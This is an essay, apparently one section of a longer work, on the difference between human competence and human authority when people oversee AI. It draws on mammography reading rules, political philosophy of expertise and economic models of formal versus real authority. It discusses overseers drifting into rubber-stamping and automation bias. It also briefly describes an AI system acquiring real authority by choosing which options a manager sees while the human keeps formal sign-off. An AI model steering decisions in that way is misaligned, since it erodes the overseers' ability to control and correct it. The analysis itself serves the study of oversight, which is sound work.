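# Keeping humans competent versus keeping humans in charge of decisions

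## Ability to do a task and the right to decide it

Competence is the ability to do a task well, or to judge whether someone else has done it well. Authority is the recognised right to make a decision that others must accept. The two are easy to confuse because many people have both. A senior surgeon, for example, knows how to operate and usually has the final say in the operating theatre. But people often have one without the other. A patient decides about an operation that she could never perform. A minister signs a budget that officials wrote and that he might struggle to explain. A trainee pilot may fly well and still has to give up the controls when the captain asks for them. Medicine, courts, government and aviation each have their own arrangements for who has the expertise and who makes the decisions, and the same question now arises wherever people supervise artificial intelligence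 (AI).

The word "authority" can be ambiguous because an expert is also called "an authority". *Authority* (2020), a philosophy article from Cambridge University Press, sets out the usual distinction between a person who is an authority on physics because of what she knows and the authority that belongs to an office. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) similarly distinguishes theoretical from practical authority. A doctor's diagnosis, an example of theoretical authority, gives her patient a reason to believe something. A directive from a practical authority gives people a reason to do something, and most theorists think this reason holds whatever the directive's content, as long as it comes from the right source in the right form. If a legislature sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, drivers have a duty to keep to it even if 60 would have been wiser. Only practical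 authority fits the definition of authority given above, so the physicist's expertise counts as competence.

The ability to do a task and the right to decide it also have different origins. The legal philosopher Andrei Marmor, in *The Dilemma of Authority*, argues that to have authority is to have a power, and that only the norms of an institution can confer it. Expertise doesn't have to be conferred. Michel Croce, in *Expert-Oriented Abilities vs. Novice-Oriented Abilities*, starts from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's definition of experts as people who hold more true beliefs and fewer false ones in their field than most people do, and who can work out answers to new questions in it. Croce imagines a Professor Ivory Tower who has no students and shares nothing with her colleagues, but is still an expert in quantum mechanics. A hospital can therefore end a doctor's right to report scans by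 sending her a letter, but the letter doesn't affect her ability to spot tumours, and no letter could restore that ability if she lost it.

### Three abilities and three forms of authority

Breast screening is a good example because the task is narrow. A radiologist reads a mammogram (a breast X-ray) and either reports it as normal or recalls the woman for further tests. Doing this task means finding any tumour in the image, while judging the result means telling whether a finished report is right. The abilities overlap, but a person can have one without much of the other. A reviewer can compare the report with last year's images or find out what later happened to the women the clinic sent home, and neither requires her to be the clinic's best reader of mammograms.

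Competence, as defined here, covers reading the image and judging the report, but not choosing the aim. Someone has to decide how many healthy women a screening programme should recall to find one more cancer. In screening software, that choice becomes a setting called the operating point, which fixes how suspicious an image must look before the software flags it. A lower threshold catches more cancers but frightens more healthy women. Radiologists can say what each threshold would do, but a woman who has never seen an X-ray may have a good view on which one she would want, because the choice depends on knowing what she values, not on skill with X-rays.

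Authority can also be divided. In Book 11 of *The Spirit of Laws* (1748), Montesquieu separated a "power of resolving", which allows its holder to lay down a rule or amend someone else's, from a "power of rejecting", which only allows its holder to annul what others have resolved. He added that when the holder of a veto approves something, he merely declares that he does not intend to use the veto. This remark fits modern sign-off procedures rather well.

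The American Medical Association (AMA) makes a similar division in *CPT Appendix S*, its rules for describing medical services that use AI, which its coding panel revised in May 2026. The appendix sorts autonomous software into three levels. Level I software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, which a doctor must either implement or reject. Level II software prepares an action and must give the doctor a reasonable opportunity to stop it before it starts. Level III software starts the action by itself and continues unless a doctor intervenes. If the doctor is busy or asleep, nothing happens at Level I, but the software's plan goes ahead at Levels II and III.

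A third form of authority is answering for the decision, which means explaining it afterwards and taking the blame if it was bad. In the England that Montesquieu described, nobody could put the monarch on trial, but the legislature could examine and punish the ministers who had advised him, so others answered for what he decided. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) finds something comparable in how companies present AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. OpenAI promised users of one such agent that "you're always in control", saying that it requests permission before consequential actions. Data & Society reads this as casting the user as the responsible actor, so the person who clicked "allow" seems to take on responsibility for the agent's work.

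Economists also distinguish between formal authority, which is the right to decide under a law, contract or rule, and real authority, which is effective control over the outcome, regardless of who holds that right.

### One task, four positions

Suppose a radiologist works with software that reads mammograms. Whether she can read them herself is a separate question from whether her hospital lets her overrule the software.

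| | She may overrule the machine | She may not overrule the machine |
|---|---|---|
| **She can read scans** | She reads and decides | She reads, but the machine's result stands |
| **She cannot read scans** | She signs the machine's readings | She passes the machine's result on |

United States regulations try to ensure that doctors who have the right to interpret mammograms are also able to do it. Under *Quality standards* in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, a doctor who wants to interpret mammograms independently normally needs a state licence, either certification in a suitable specialty or three months of formal training, 60 hours of mammography education, and 240 examinations read under direct supervision within six months. Inspectors then check that she has read at least 960 examinations in the previous 24 months. If she falls short, she may not read alone again until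 she has read 240 under supervision, or enough to bring her total back to 960 if that is fewer. The right to decide thus depends on recent practice, though this requirement sets no score that she must reach on the examinations.

Suppose the software drafts every report for ten years while the doctor signs, and she loses the ability to find a tumour that the software missed. She then has authority without competence, because her licence is unchanged and her signature still makes the report official. Natoe AI (2026), a company that sells remote scan reading to American hospitals, has announced a similar workflow, though its announcement does not show any loss of skill. A structured draft is ready before the radiologist opens a case, and no reading reaches the ordering physician without a radiologist's signature. The company uses board-certified specialists and argues that drafts free their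 attention for the clinical decision. That may well be true, but a hospital would receive the same signed reports if it were false. The 960-examination rule might not help either, because a doctor who had lost the skill would easily pass if her clinic logged each signed draft as an interpretation.

The reverse also happens between humans, when someone is competent at a task but has no authority to decide it. A doctor who is requalifying reads the mammogram, but under the eCFR definition of direct supervision another physician reviews, discusses and confirms her diagnosis and signs the report. Even if she is right every time, the decision isn't hers. The nearest arrangement with a machine in the supervisor's place comes from the Berlin company Vara, which announced in September 2026 that it had won European certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms with no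 radiologist reading them. A radiologist at a clinic that used the software would have no say over those images, though she could read them, because they would never reach her.

How far this will go is unclear. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that every examination the software does not clear still goes to at least one radiologist, and that national guidelines determine whether any programme adopts the system. In the main study behind the certification, which covered 463,094 women at 12 German sites, radiologists who read with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 in the comparison group. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the groups were not randomly assigned. The result is encouraging for AI as an assistant, but it is much weaker evidence for letting the software close cases alone, because radiologists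 were still reading the scans.

In the last position the doctor can neither read the scan nor overrule the machine. This can be less harmful than it sounds. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that examines retinal images for eye damage from diabetes in primary care. According to The Next Web, no clinician interprets the result. Most family doctors never had an eye specialist's skill with such images, so they have lost little.

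In these cases, authority over the reading has moved to the people who approved the device and set its limits. Vara has a monitoring system that returns a clinic to full radiologist reading when cancer detection, recall rates or other signals leave a defined range. Whoever defines that range has real power over scans they will never look at. The safeguard works only if the clinic still has radiologists who can read the scans that the machine had been reading.

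### When the work moves and the signature stays

AI makes this pressing because software can take over the reading of a scan but not the licence to report it. A doctor's colleague can both read a scan and sign the report, but drafting software separates the two tasks. *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a tool that writes preliminary report text for chest X-rays. The designation speeds up review but is not an approval. In April 2026 the head of New York's public hospital system told a conference that it could replace "a great deal of radiologists with AI" if regulation allowed, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026). On that view, regulation, more than the work itself, is why those radiologists are still needed. Semafor adds that the number of American radiologists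 has so far grown. Under the EU's AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" (European Commission, *Article 26*). An employer can give someone authority by appointing them, but competence takes continuing work, and the machine may be doing the work that used to maintain it.

*The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece published by the World Economic Forum in July 2026, gives that worry its name. A closing note attributes its views to the author alone. The piece argues that people stay competent to oversee a system by practising the task that the system now does. As the system improves, people give it more work and practise less, which can make them worse at overseeing it. Eventually, it says, oversight "becomes a signature" because the overseer can no longer do the job unaided.

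The mechanism is plausible, but the article is more confident in it than its evidence justifies. It cites a set of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts score about 65%, while the leading AI model's score rose from 39% in 2023 to roughly 94% in 2026. These scores show that machines improved quickly, not that any human got worse. The article also cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots went along with faulty automation about 55% of the time, even with the contradicting information in front of them. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without checking it against other evidence. The finding concerns what working pilots failed to check, so it doesn't show whether they had lost the ability to fly. For deskilling proper, the loss of an ability through disuse, the article offers a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years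 reviewing AI-drafted contracts.

The article's closing test, whether the human "could still do the job without the AI", also conflates the ability to do a job with the ability to recognise bad work. An overseer needs the latter, and how much it depends on the former is an open question. This objection weakens the proposed remedies less than the diagnosis. The remedies are to require overseers to demonstrate that they can override the system and to give them regular practice without it, as pilots have.

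In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that extended use of AI degrades the cognitive capacities that reliable oversight needs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for human oversight, says more cautiously that using AI "may undermine" the necessary expertise, and that organisations should therefore invest in maintaining it. The gradual disempowerment thesis extends the concern from individual overseers to whole societies, which might lose influence over their own institutions as machines take over the work.

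### Two claims and what would refute them

The oversight paradox runs together two claims that could be true or false separately.

1. If a person has the authority to approve proposals but lacks the competence to judge them, her approval will become rubber-stamping.
2. If a competent person loses the authority to decide a matter, her competence in it will decay.

Rubber-stamping means approving proposals in a way that would not change if the proposals were bad. To test the first claim, a researcher has to slip bad proposals in among good ones and compare how often reviewers approve each kind. Counting overrides, or decisions that depart from a recommendation, is not enough. Suppose 30 of 1,000 machine-drafted reports are wrong. A doctor who signs everything catches none of them. A doctor who rejects 30 reports at random will, on average, catch about one wrong report and reject about 29 good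 ones. She rejects as many reports as a perfect reviewer would, but she is just as likely to approve a bad report as a good one.

Effort and confidence can also mislead. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people as they oversaw AI agents. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect in the code. Their confidence stayed flat from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied widely. It would count against the first claim if reviewers who demonstrably cannot judge the work themselves still stopped bad proposals more often than good ones, perhaps by questioning the proposer or getting a second opinion. If skilled reviewers approved bad proposals just as often as unskilled reviewers did, the claim as worded would still stand, but training reviewers would no longer look like a solution.

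The second claim would fail if people who lost the right to decide kept their skill as well as colleagues who retained that right, when both were tested before the change and again some years later. This is hard to test because people who lose authority tend to lose practice too. When software closes normal mammograms on its own, the radiologist loses both the decision and the chance to practise on those images. American mammography rules separate the two. A doctor whose practice has lapsed can requalify by reading up to 240 examinations that someone else signs. The regulators evidently assume that reading without deciding can restore a skill. They may be wrong, since the rule doesn't show that this works. But if they are right, lost practice causes the loss of skill, and a fair test of the second claim has to study people who kept doing the work after the decision passed to someone else.

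## Why knowing more does not by itself give the right to decide

In Book VI of the *Republic*, Plato describes a ship whose owner is bigger and stronger than anyone else on board but rather deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of seafaring. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, though none of them has learned navigation and they insist that nobody can teach it. They drug the owner or get him drunk, take over the ship and feast on its stores. They dismiss the true navigator, who has studied the seasons, the stars and the winds, as a useless stargazer. Readers usually take the owner to be the people of Athens, the sailors to be their politicians and the navigator to be the philosopher, who in Plato's view ought to rule.

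Behind the story is an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some people know better than others what should be done.
2. Decisions should be made well.
3. So the people who know better should decide.

Suppose an elected defence minister orders an offensive. His most senior general tells him that it will fail and explains why, but the minister goes ahead. The offensive fails for the reasons the general gave. By Plato's argument, the general should have decided, because he knew better and a great deal depended on deciding well, but democracies give the decision to the minister.

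### The missing premise

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which ones they are. In an earlier paper, he wrote that if some people know what everyone ought to do, that looks like a strong but not conclusive reason to give them the power to see it done. But he denies that their right to rule follows from their knowledge. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks, calling the inference the expert/boss fallacy. Even a doctor's right to operate, he points out, comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most citizens have never consented to their government.

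Knowing more gives someone a right to rule only if some further principle links the two. *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of a Cato Unbound online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, considers the obvious candidate, that whoever knows best may make the laws and enforce them. If that were true, Catholics' right to rule everyone else would depend only on whether Catholicism was correct. Few non-Catholics would accept that, and the argument is no better when it is made for economists.

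Estlund holds that a claim to expertise justifies political power only if it is acceptable from every reasonable point of view. He excludes people who are crazy or vicious, such as those who think their race has a right to rule others, but he includes many who are mistaken. An atheist may be wrong about God and still have an objection that counts. Estlund conjectures that no division of citizens into the wise and the less wise would pass this test. Caplan controlled for race, class, gender and religion when he studied how economic education affects people's views, but Estlund thinks a reasonable citizen could still suspect some other bias that correlates with education and that nobody has noticed yet.

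In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability* (2006), Caplan called Estlund's argument close to a circular defence of democracy, and thought "because I know best" a better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". In Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006), he added that majorities boss people around too. If a panel of economists blocks a tariff, it mostly stops the majority from bossing consumers. Such a panel would hold what Montesquieu called a power of rejecting. So would a general with a veto over offensives, who could stop the minister's attack but not order one of his own. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund conceded that a majority bosses people just as much as an expert panel would. He wrote that his question wasn't rhetorical and that it sometimes has a good answer.

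Estlund therefore has to explain why the majority has authority even when it is wrong. Fairness alone can't explain this, because a coin toss is fair and nobody would accept laws that came from one. His model is the jury trial. A jailer who correctly believes that a prisoner is innocent still may not free him after a proper trial has convicted him. But the verdict binds the jailer only because trials, with their evidence and cross-examination, tend to do better than chance.

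Estlund thinks democratic laws bind people in the same way, a view he calls epistemic proceduralism. The procedure has to make better decisions than a coin toss, and it has to be the best of those that all reasonable people could accept, but it doesn't have to make better decisions than experts would. If the minister holds office under such a procedure, the general, like the jailer, is bound by the order even though he knows he is right, within limits that Estlund leaves open.

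Estlund's argument is weakest on consent. He holds that an authority can bind people who never agreed to it, provided they would have been wrong to refuse. Yet he admits that if someone wrongly refuses to lend a car, nobody may take it. Authority is different, in his view, because it only places people under an obligation and does not interfere with their bodies or property. That distinction is easier to accept in his example of helping to clean a garage than in the case of advancing under fire.

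### What the expert is an expert in

Unlike Estlund, the bioethicist Robert Veatch was not willing to suppose that experts know everything that matters. In a 1973 article, he called it "generalization of expertise" to assume mistakenly that people with technical knowledge of a subject are also experts in the value judgments it involves. Setting the recall threshold in breast screening involves such a judgment. So does deciding how much pain an extra month of life is worth, which is one reason patients may refuse treatment. Plato himself had noticed this limit to expertise. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates remarks that a pilot who lands his passengers safely doesn't know which of them he has benefited, since some might have been better off drowned. Similarly, the navigator in the *Republic* can know how to reach a port without knowing which port the owner should want.

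In the wartime case, a lot depends on what the general is right about. If he is right that the tanks will run out of fuel before they reach the river, that is within his expertise, and Veatch's argument doesn't support the minister. He may also be wise to think the province isn't worth 10,000 lives, but his military training didn't teach him that. Real advice tends to mix the two kinds of claim. "Too risky", for example, combines an estimate of the danger with a judgment about how much danger to accept.

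*Moral Expertise in the Clinic* (McClimans and Slowther, 2016) describes how some philosophers go further than Veatch, arguing that with so many reasonable moral values in competition, nobody can claim expertise in what another person ought to do. Veatch's point would hold even if there were moral experts, as long as technical training doesn't produce them.

In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture he gave in Chile, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1985) made a similar objection to guardianship, or rule by an elite with the moral understanding, technical knowledge and virtue to pursue the public good. He applied it to nuclear weapons policy, where the case for guardians is about the strongest, since few subjects are as complex and no mistakes could do as much harm. Many of the questions in this field are moral ones, such as whether a country may threaten a war that it would be wrong to fight,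 whether it should destroy an enemy's cities if the enemy destroys its own, and at what point surrender would be better than going on. Dahl saw no reason to think weapons specialists especially qualified to answer these questions, and he suspected that their work might even dull their moral sense.

More knowledge would not settle a choice between risks, because the choice also depends on one's attitude to risk. Dahl imagined two strategies. Under the first, nuclear war is less likely but would kill almost every American. Under the second, war is more likely but would kill about a quarter of them. Suppose all the experts agree that the chance of war is 1% under the first strategy and 4% under the second. Either way, the expected death toll is about 1% of the population (0.01 × 1 and 0.04 × 0.25). But only the first strategy could wipe out the country, and no expert can say whether avoiding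 that is worth a fourfold increase in the chance of war.

Dahl also thought experts less reliable in their own fields than they appear. After American planners put several independently targeted warheads on each missile, the Soviet Union did the same and arms control became harder, as critics had predicted largely from common sense. In 1982 the warning centre of North America's air defence command still had no reliable emergency power supply. Dahl chose these embarrassing examples, and they don't show that laypeople would have done better. Fabienne Peter argues more generally, in *Political Authority and Expertise*, that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has sufficiently robust expertise. Shaveko (2024), in *The democracy and substantive justice*, criticises Dahl and argues that governing takes virtues and competencies that some people inevitably have more of,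 which puts universal suffrage in question.

Dahl's answer holds even if Shaveko is right about this. However much the guardians knew, citizens would have to trust them not to serve themselves, and he thought no regime had found a satisfactory way to select them, train them or remove the bad ones. He distinguishes guardianship from delegation, in which an elected government can let a general run a campaign and remove him from command if he runs it badly. Under guardianship, the people give up their authority and can recover it only by revolution. Dahl could therefore let the general decide a great deal, as long as somebody who answers to voters can still overrule him. For nuclear weapons, even elected governments may not meet that condition. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, Sterre van Buuren concludes that no current idea of what nuclear strategy requires makes nuclear policy sufficiently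 compatible with democracy.

### The right to be wrong

The military is a special case because experts who command an army can take the decision by force. In *The Civil-military Problematique* (1996), the political scientist Peter Feaver described the problem as how to have a military strong enough to do anything civilians ask and subordinate enough to do only what they authorise. His best-known answer is that civilians have a right to be wrong.

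In June 2011, President Obama announced a withdrawal from Afghanistan that left the generals with fewer troops than they thought they needed. Feaver (2011), in *President's Wrong Is His Right*, thought the plan extraordinarily risky. He saw no military sense in interrupting the following summer's fighting season, and the only explanation he could find was that the president wanted the troops home before the election. He still held that Obama was within his rights. The generals had offered a range of options, including some they disliked, had said how dangerous each was, and had then obeyed. In his words, "the military gets to say this is a high-risk plan", and the president gets to accept the risk and impose it on them. If the president turned out to be wrong, it would be up to the voters to deal with him.

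This case resembles that of the general and the minister but is harder in one respect, because Feaver suspected a bad motive as well as a bad judgment. In Feaver's account, the general should make sure the minister hears the warning, and then obey. He may not offer only minor variants of the plan he prefers, because that would take the decision away from the minister while leaving the minister formally in charge.

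Accountability to voters is a slow remedy, though. The soldiers die before the election, and the people of the country where they are fighting don't get a vote. Feaver says a president owes the troops a convincing reason for risking their lives, but he doesn't make the right to command depend on giving one.

Generals can also be wrong. In late 2006 President Bush's key commanders advised against sending more troops to Iraq, and he sent them anyway, in what became known as the surge. In *The Right to Be Right*, Feaver (2011) concluded that the episode vindicated neither "professional supremacists", who worry most about politicians ignoring or micromanaging the military, nor "civilian supremacists", who want civilians to direct the key decisions even when officers disagree. Deferring to the commanders would have meant no surge, while following the civilian supremacists to the letter might have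 caused a revolt of the generals and destroyed the surge's political support at home. Feaver thinks Bush's mixture of the two approaches worked better than either would have alone, but he was on Bush's National Security Council staff at the time, so he is not a neutral judge.

### Whether people are owed competent decisions

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan asks readers to imagine a jury that ignores the evidence, or convicts a man because it dislikes him. That verdict is unjust to the defendant, and the state should not enforce it. Brennan thinks that whenever a government imposes a high-stakes decision by force, the people subject to it likewise have a right that a competent body makes it, competently and in good faith. He argues that electorates often fail this standard, so he is willing to consider epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. This could mean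 an exam for voters, extra votes for the well informed, or a council of experts with a veto.

Brennan claims only that incompetence can disqualify someone from being boss, not that knowledge makes anyone boss, so he doesn't commit the expert/boss fallacy. Both he and Estlund use juries as an example. For Estlund, a verdict binds if the trial was properly conducted and trials of that kind tend to get things right. Brennan also considers how the particular jurors reasoned.

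Under his principle, a wrong decision isn't necessarily an incompetent one. The soldiers can't complain of incompetence if the minister listened to the general, understood him and misjudged the odds, but they can if he never opened the file, and that seems right. Their complaint would be a reason for somebody to check the minister or replace him. It wouldn't put the general in charge, because he may understand supply lines perfectly and know nothing about the country's allies or its finances.

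The usual reply is that no acceptable test of competence exists. *Authority and Expertise* adds that, in a society with many different outlooks, citizens normally either have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts or have reason to obey different experts. Governments do test competence in narrow tasks, as the American rules for reading mammograms attempt to do. But doctors agree on what a tumour is, and a biopsy can show who was right, whereas people who disagree about politics will also disagree about which answers a good voter would give. A quiz on plain facts would avoid that dispute, but it might measure the wrong thing. Estlund notes that parents do badly in polls on important matters of health and education, and it would be rash to conclude that they can't bring up children. Officials can also misuse tests, as they did in the American South, where they used literacy tests to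 keep Black citizens from voting.

Brennan has replied that citizens could choose the test democratically, and that it would only have to improve on what democracies do now. This is a fair answer to the claim that no test could ever be acceptable. But the test would then get its authority from the vote that adopted it, and those who passed would hold power because their fellow citizens had agreed to the arrangement, not because of their knowledge alone.

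### What legitimacy leaves out

A minister can therefore have a legitimate right to give an order that he is not competent to judge. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* quotes Feaver as saying that civilians who are less expert "are still rightfully in charge". But this right does not help the minister win a war, and the arguments for it depend on some competence elsewhere in the system. Estlund's procedure has to do better than chance, and Feaver's president has to hear an honest warning from his generals.

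The right to decide does not guarantee control either. Payne (2023) uses the Iraq War to study how civilian leaders try to avoid the political damage of being seen to go against the military. In *Right or Wrong*, Feaver (2025) looks back over thirty years of American experience and acknowledges that the right to be wrong strains military professionalism.

The nuclear "Football", a locked briefcase holding the coded messages with which an American president would order a nuclear attack, is an extreme example. The president had the right to give that order. But Dahl quotes Bill Gulley, who oversaw the briefcase from the Johnson to the Carter administration, as saying that no new president in that time received more than one briefing on its contents, and that none could open it. Only a few aides, junior officers and the head of the White House Military Office had the combination. If the man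 carrying the case had suffered a heart attack on his way to the president, somebody would have had to blow it open.

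## Formal authority, real authority and the incentive to know

In most organisations, the gap between the right to decide and control over the decision is less dramatic than it was with the nuclear briefcase. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the company's divisions propose. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole use this example in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) to introduce a model of how one party can hold formal authority while another holds real authority.

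Following Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, they attribute the gap to unequal information. A boss can always overrule her subordinate, but she has little reason to if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants. She can, however, spend time learning more. The model therefore treats competence, meaning the ability to judge a particular proposal, as partly a choice, and it predicts when a person with authority will choose to do without it.

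### A director, a radiologist and a scanner

Suppose a hospital director (the principal) has to choose a new scanner, and the head of radiology (the agent) advises her. Several scanners are on the market, and they all look alike to both of them until somebody investigates. The best scanner for the director, who worries about the budget, would be worth B to her. The best scanner for the radiologist, perhaps one that suits his research, would be worth b to him. Each would also find at least one scanner disastrous. Buying nothing is worth zero to both.

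The rest of the model needs four quantities:

- E is the probability that the director finds out what every scanner is worth. She can raise it by working harder, at a cost of g_P(E).
- e is the same probability for the radiologist, and his cost is g_A(e).
- α is the share of B that the director can expect if the hospital buys the radiologist's favourite.
- β is the share of b that the radiologist can expect if the hospital buys the director's favourite.

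Both shares are greater than 0 and no greater than 1. The radiologist's favourite is worth nine-tenths as much to the director as her own if α is 0.9, and a fifth as much if α is 0.2.

Both of them investigate, and then the radiologist makes a recommendation. If the director has learned what the scanners are worth, she buys her own favourite, whatever he recommends. If only the radiologist knows, he recommends his favourite and she approves it. If neither knows, the hospital buys nothing. Their expected payoffs are therefore:

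Director: EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)

Radiologist: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e)

Approving a scanner she knows nothing about is the best the director can do. If she picked one herself she might pick the disastrous one, and if she refused to buy anything she would get zero. Approving the radiologist's recommendation gives her αB on average, which is less than she would like but more than nothing. He therefore has real authority, even though the formal authority is still hers. This is rubber-stamping in the sense defined earlier, since she would sign whether his favourite was worth nine-tenths of B to her or one-tenth, but it doesn't require her to be lazy or in awe of him.

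### How much each of them will want to know

If the director becomes informed, she gets B. If she doesn't, she gets αeB on average, because the radiologist finds something to recommend with probability e and it is worth αB to her. She gains the difference by becoming informed, so she keeps investigating until a little more certainty would cost as much as it is worth. The radiologist's effort makes a difference only when the director is uninformed, which happens with probability 1 − E. This gives two conditions, in which g_P′ and g_A′ stand for the cost of slightly raising each probability:

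(1 − αe)B = g_P′(E)

(1 − E)b = g_A′(e)

The first condition implies that the director investigates less if the radiologist advising her is better informed or has interests closer to hers. The second implies that the radiologist investigates less if the director investigates more, because she is then more likely to make his work pointless.

The second condition gives a manager a reason to stay ignorant. If she has too many subordinates to check properly, she loses control, but each of them has more reason to show initiative. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a well-designed organisation always overloads its managers to some extent. In principle, a manager could get the same effect by promising to check less, but nobody would believe her. Urgency also makes her more likely to approve proposals without checking them, because a long investigation is worth less if the product will soon be obsolete.

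If the director gives the radiologist the right to decide, her condition becomes (1 − e)B = g_P′(E) and his becomes (1 − βE)b = g_A′(e). She now investigates less and he investigates more, since nobody can overrule him. In this model people learn more about a decision when it is theirs to make, which is one way competence could decay without authority. The same reasoning would apply to officials deciding whether to invest in expertise.

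### When the adviser is an AI

Suppose the director takes advice from purchasing software instead of the radiologist. The software's developers determine how often it finds a good scanner, so e no longer depends on anything the director does. The second condition no longer applies, but the first still applies to her.

The following figures are worked out from the model's equations and do not appear in the 1997 paper. Let B be 1 and let the director's effort cost her E²/2, so that the first condition becomes E = 1 − αe. Suppose α is 0.9. The director does enough work to be informed 55% of the time if the software finds a good scanner half the time, but only 14.5% of the time if it succeeds 95% of the time. Suppose α then falls to 0.2 without her noticing, perhaps because the vendor has begun to take commissions from a manufacturer.

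| | Weaker software (e = 0.5) | Better software (e = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance that she is informed (E)** | 0.55 | 0.145 |
| **Her payoff before effort costs, α = 0.9** | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| **The same after α falls unnoticed to 0.2** | 0.60 | 0.31 |

She was right to check the better software less, because she got a better result for less work. But checking less also left her more exposed, since the same hidden change lowers her result by 0.57 with the better software and by about 0.16 with the weaker one. If she had noticed the change, she would have raised E to 0.81 and got about 0.85 before subtracting her effort, though she would have worked much harder.

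A lot therefore depends on whether she would notice. She can compare the software's recommendation with her own favourite only when she has investigated, which she now does about one time in seven. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes De Véricourt and Gurkan's related result that people supervising a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they explore too little. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points to another difficulty. A system that chooses which options a manager sees and how to frame the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority while the manager keeps the formal sign-off. The director might then investigate every scanner on the list without learning about the one that the software left out.

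Overload also looks worse with an AI adviser. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) asks how many AI agents a human expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue. In the 1997 model, an overloaded manager loses some control, but this is partly offset because her subordinates work harder when she is less likely to overrule them. Someone who oversees too many AI agents may get more work done, but the agents don't work harder because they are supervised less.

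### Approving only in return for information

The director's formal authority can still be useful when she is uninformed. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole explain that it becomes useless in their model only because they assumed that the agent's favourite project is never worse for her than buying nothing. They then consider a case in which the agent might propose a third project that would lose her money. She still can't tell the projects apart, but she can refuse to approve anything until the agent shows her information that rules out the loss-making one.

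Without knowing how a scanner works, the director could decline to sign until the radiologist produced a binding quotation that included installation and ten years of maintenance. This is an exception, at least in theory, to the claim that authority without competence becomes rubber-stamping, because she stops the worst proposals even though she could not have chosen the scanner herself. It doesn't get her the scanner she would have chosen had she been able to judge, because she goes back to approving the radiologist's favourite once he has ruled out the loss.

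The radiologist might not have volunteered the quotation. Aghion and Tirole also work out when a subordinate would want to give his boss information that makes her own investigation easier. He gains βb if she becomes informed but gives up the eb he could expect from having real authority, so he helps her only if β is greater than e. An adviser who knows a lot and wants something different from what his boss wants will prefer to keep her uninformed, and he is the adviser whose disclosure she most needs to demand.

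For this to work, the information has to be "hard", meaning that she can verify it without effort or expense. A binding quotation is fairly hard. The radiologist's assurance that he has looked into the costs is soft, and so is a fluent explanation from an AI system if only an expert could check it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) argues that human approval is substantive only when the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, request further checks, and actually override or escalate a recommendation. It adds that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI. The director also needs some competence to know which document to ask for, though much less than she would need to choose a scanner.

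### When the human is the agent

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to a firm that employs a person and also owns an AI system. The firm is the principal and decides which of the two has the final say. E becomes the quality of the AI, the probability that it finds the best option for the firm, and the AI needs no effort to find it. The person is the agent and still has to work to learn anything. Whichever doesn't have the final say reports to the other, and the report matters only if the one with the final say has found nothing.

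The person works until (1 − Eβ)b = g′(e) if she decides, and until (1 − E)b = g′(e) if the AI decides. Since β is at most 1, she never works harder when the AI decides. Athey and colleagues say she is tempted to fall "asleep at the wheel" because the AI so often makes her work irrelevant. The firm's payoff is eαB + (1 − e)EB if the person decides and EB + (1 − E)eαB if the AI decides.

The figures below are again illustrative, with b = B = 1, a cost of effort of e²/2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.5.

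| AI quality (E) | Human effort if she decides | Human effort if the AI decides | Firm's payoff if she decides | Firm's payoff if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 0.525 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

In this example, the firm should leave the decision with the person until the AI's quality passes 0.875, and then give it to the AI. Keeping the decision slows the decline in her effort as the AI improves, but doesn't prevent it. If she loses the decision, her effort almost disappears. At a quality of 0.95, giving the AI the final say gains the firm about 0.03 and cuts her effort by nine-tenths. A firm that cares only about the current decision will accept that loss of effort in exchange for the gain.

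These figures come directly from the payoffs. Athey and colleagues also give a shortcut formula for this kind of cost curve, but it doesn't follow from their own effort conditions because it inverts the ratio of the two effort levels. With these numbers, it would favour the AI even at a quality of 0.5.

In this example, a person with no AI at all would work hard enough to get the firm 0.90, which is more than it gets from either arrangement until the AI's quality reaches about 0.89. This is partly an artefact of the simple cost curve, under which an unassisted person always finds out what she needs to know. But Athey and colleagues reach a similar conclusion more generally. If people's effort responds strongly to how good the AI is, a firm may do better with a worse AI than it could have had. It may even want what they call an "antagonistic AI", a biased one whose choices the employee dislikes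 so much that she works harder to keep it from making them.

### Recruiters with a good AI and a bad one

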